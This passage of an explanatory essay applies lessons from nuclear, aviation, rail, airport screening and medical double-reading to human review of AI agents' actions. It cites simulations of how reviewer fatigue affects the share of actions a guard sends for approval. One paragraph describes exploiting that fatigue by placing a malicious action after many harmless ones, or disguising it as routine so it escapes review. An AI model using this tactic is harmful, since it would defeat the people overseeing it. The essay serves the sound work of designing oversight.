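An operator who begins 30 minutes after an alarm and takes 10 minutes to start a pump will finish at 40 minutes. If the pump must be started within 50 minutes of the alarm, that leaves 10 minutes to spare. If the deadline is 35 minutes, the pump must start automatically.

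ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle, based on the idea that people make most mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms they don't yet understand. It was not worked out by timing operators. The best-known example of such mistakes is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Emergency cooling pumps started automatically within minutes of a fault, but operators misread the water level and cut the flow, and part of the reactor core melted. ONR allows operators to act early, for example by starting a safety system before it starts itself, but expects the design to stop them from switching off one that is working correctly.

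Simple tasks can be exceptions. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already paying attention to the load, faces only a few clear faults, and responds to all of them by stopping the crane. A pilot who hears "Climb, climb" is in much the same position, so it is reasonable to expect a response within seconds.

ONR is revising the principles behind this rule and expects the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, still tells designers to minimise the need for people to step in quickly. It also tells them to allow for the time and information people need when they take over from automation, a concern Bainbridge raised in 1983.

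### Breaks, planted targets and pointing

Half an hour of rest fully restored Mackworth's tired volunteers. European rules also limit how long airport screeners watch without a break. Screeners normally examine X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least ten. Staffing one machine continuously therefore takes the equivalent of at least one and a half screeners.

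The benefit is less certain among professionals. In a 2020 study by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners examined simulated baggage for an hour without the prescribed breaks, and their detection did not clearly decline. Much shorter breaks have also had mixed results. Ariga and Lleras reported in 2011 that people's performance did not decline if they twice left a watching task for a moment, but Helton and Russell argued the next year that such breaks may not help. Rotation is easy to arrange when there is other work to do, but it can't be expected to remove the prevalence effect, because a rested screener still hardly ever sees a bomb.

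Because real weapons are rare, airports use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. This makes targets more common and gives the screener feedback, as did the practice that helped Wolfe's volunteers. The signal detection formulas give an idea of the possible gain. For the observer with a d′ of 3 who tries to make as few mistakes as possible, raising the rate of targets from one in 1,000 to one in 50 cuts misses from 79% to 42%. False alarms rise from about 7 to 260 in every 100,000 harmless bags, which is a small drawback.

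Real bombs are too rare for anyone to measure whether planted pictures help screeners find them. Screeners may also learn to recognise the planted pictures if they look artificial. But the software records how often each screener misses a planted picture. A screener who sees three an hour will have seen 300 after 100 hours at the screen, enough to estimate a miss rate of a few per cent.

It would be easy to slip a fake dangerous command into an AI agent's approval prompts, as Anthropic did once per session in its experiment, whereas nobody can send a fake train past a lookout several times an hour. Bainbridge's objection that staged failures breed distrust matters less for approval prompts, because reviewers need some distrust. Programmers would have to put up with the interruptions, though.

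Japanese railway workers use a method called pointing and calling. A driver approaching a signal points at it and says aloud what it shows. In 1994 Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute tested the method in a laboratory, on a simple task:

| What people did before each action | Mistakes per 100 actions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 |
| Called out | 1.00 |
| Pointed | 0.75 |
| Pointed and called out | 0.38 |

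Pointing and calling together cut mistakes by 84%. The New York subway adopted only the pointing, in 1996. Conductors must point at a striped board opposite the middle of the platform before they open the doors, to show that the train has stopped in the right place. The operator reported that the number of trains stopping in the wrong place fell by 57% within two years, although a before-and-after count can't rule out other causes.

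Pointing and calling has an advantage over the AWS button because a driver has to look at the signal to name its colour. Some software similarly makes users type a project's name before they can delete it. That works for rare actions, but a programmer who had to type out 200 commands a day would soon start copying and pasting them.

### A second checker

If one person fails one time in ten, two people checking the same thing would both fail one time in a hundred only if their failures were independent. They usually aren't. The two people may see the same misleading display, have had the same training, or be reluctant to contradict each other. Each may also relax because the other is there.

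In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote a handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that lets engineers adjust for this. If N is the second checker's own chance of failing, the handbook gives the chance that the second fails when the first already has. With N at 10%, the results are:

| Dependence between the checkers | Chance that the second also fails | With N at 10% | Chance that both fail |
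|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 23% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The formulas come from expert judgement, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, but they imply that a second checker who is highly dependent on the first doesn't quite halve the failures. In its draft, ONR tells companies to assess dependence between people, and between people and machines, so that they don't get an unrealistically low error rate by multiplying the separate rates together.

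Many breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, and a 2008 review by Paul Taylor and Henry Potts found that this raised the number of cancers detected by about a tenth. Suppose the first reader misses 30 cancers in 100, as the radiologists did when Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested them. An independent second reader with the same miss rate would raise detection from 70 to 91. A rise of a tenth takes it only to 77, so the second reader would be missing 23 of the 30 cancers that the first missed. This must be partly because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. The 30% miss rate may also be too high for these programmes, in which case the readers' misses would be closer to independent than this calculation suggests.

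Anthropic's results have the same pattern, because the testers refused fewer of the commands that the classifier had missed. A second check is most useful when it uses different evidence from the first. For example, one reviewer could read a piece of code while another writes tests without having seen it.

### When more oversight is less safe

The number of things a person has to check may matter as much as how carefully they check them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a guard that decides which of an AI agent's actions to send to a human reviewer. In the model, each action sent tires the reviewer and makes them a little worse at judging the next.

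Turan, an independent researcher, took 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be difficult, and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. An AI model scored each action for risk. The guard allowed those below a chosen score and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer, who caught every danger up to a certain capacity. After that, the chance of catching one fell by two percentage points with each action, down to a floor of 20%:

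reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (actions reviewed − capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is therefore down to 20% after 65 actions. Turan tried every cut-off score and found the safest one for each capacity:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
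| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the human reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds of them, because the reviewer tires and lets dangerous actions through. Sending too few is also unsafe, because the guard then lets dangerous actions through itself.

This result comes from a simulation, not a trial with people, and it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan says. The assumption also shows when sending a reviewer an extra action does harm. Suppose a reviewer is past capacity and down to 60% reliability, with one dangerous action still to come. Sending an extra action that has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous prevents 0.0006 accidents on average. It also lowers the reviewer's reliability on the later action by two percentage points, which causes 0.02 accidents, about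 33 times as many. If the extra action had an even chance of being dangerous, sending it would be well worthwhile.

Real reviewers may tire more slowly than the simulated one, recover during breaks, or never be as good. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, whereas the simulated reviewer starts at 100%. The labels are also debatable because they are one person's judgement. When Turan had an AI model play three kinds of reviewer, the cautious one called 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

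An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by placing a malicious action after many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% kept the reviewer from tiring until about 100 harmless actions. By 250, it did no better than the first guard. The simulation assumes that the malicious action reaches the reviewer, but a guard that sends fewer actions also makes it easier for an attacker to disguise the malicious action as routine, so that nobody reviews it.

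### Asking people less often

Several proposals for supervising AI agents aim to use people's attention more sparingly. In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend using an action's risk and reversibility to choose when a person should decide. Singapore's government framework for AI agents, which they cite, calls for human approval of high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has marked as off limits.

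One such point comes before the work starts, when the agent presents its plan. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions. But approving a plan doesn't stop the agent from departing from it unless something checks each later action against the plan. Software can do this, for example by blocking any file or website that the plan didn't mention.

Bengio and colleagues also describe graduated autonomy, in which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. But only actions that gave the agent a real chance to do harm are evidence of reliability. For example, a thousand correct runs of a test suite are little evidence of how the agent will handle a live database.

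Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberately pausing the agent's work, training people to recognise fatigue, rotating overseers, and having people practise to maintain their own skills. They do not report testing how well these measures work for AI agents.

A company could go further and give the review to someone who did not request the work. That reviewer would have less reason to favour approval, but would know less about what the user meant and would spend the day on a monotonous job. It would make sense to use separate reviewers only for the few changes that could do serious damage, and to rotate the reviewers.

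### The conditions for relying on a person

A human check can be counted on only if the person has enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm is done. Designers can calculate this time in advance, as with sighting distances and ONR's 30 minutes.

The person also needs a visible cue that looks different when there is danger. An alarm or a list of the commands an agent ran can provide this cue. A summary is not enough if it reads the same whether or not there is danger.

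People can be counted on to check cases only when there are few enough to handle. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, about one every two and a half seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) now tells companies not to present more alarms than operators can act on, and to leave out any that do not need their attention.

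Practice has to include the rare case, with feedback on whether the person got it right. Someone who has approved 10,000 harmless commands may never have had to refuse a command.

Finally, the check needs to be independent of whatever it is meant to catch. The person should have a different source of information from the automatic safeguard and should not rely on the word of whoever made the mistake.

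A company can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions by planting dangerous commands in their ordinary work. A reviewer would have to catch 29 in a row before the company could be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than one in ten.
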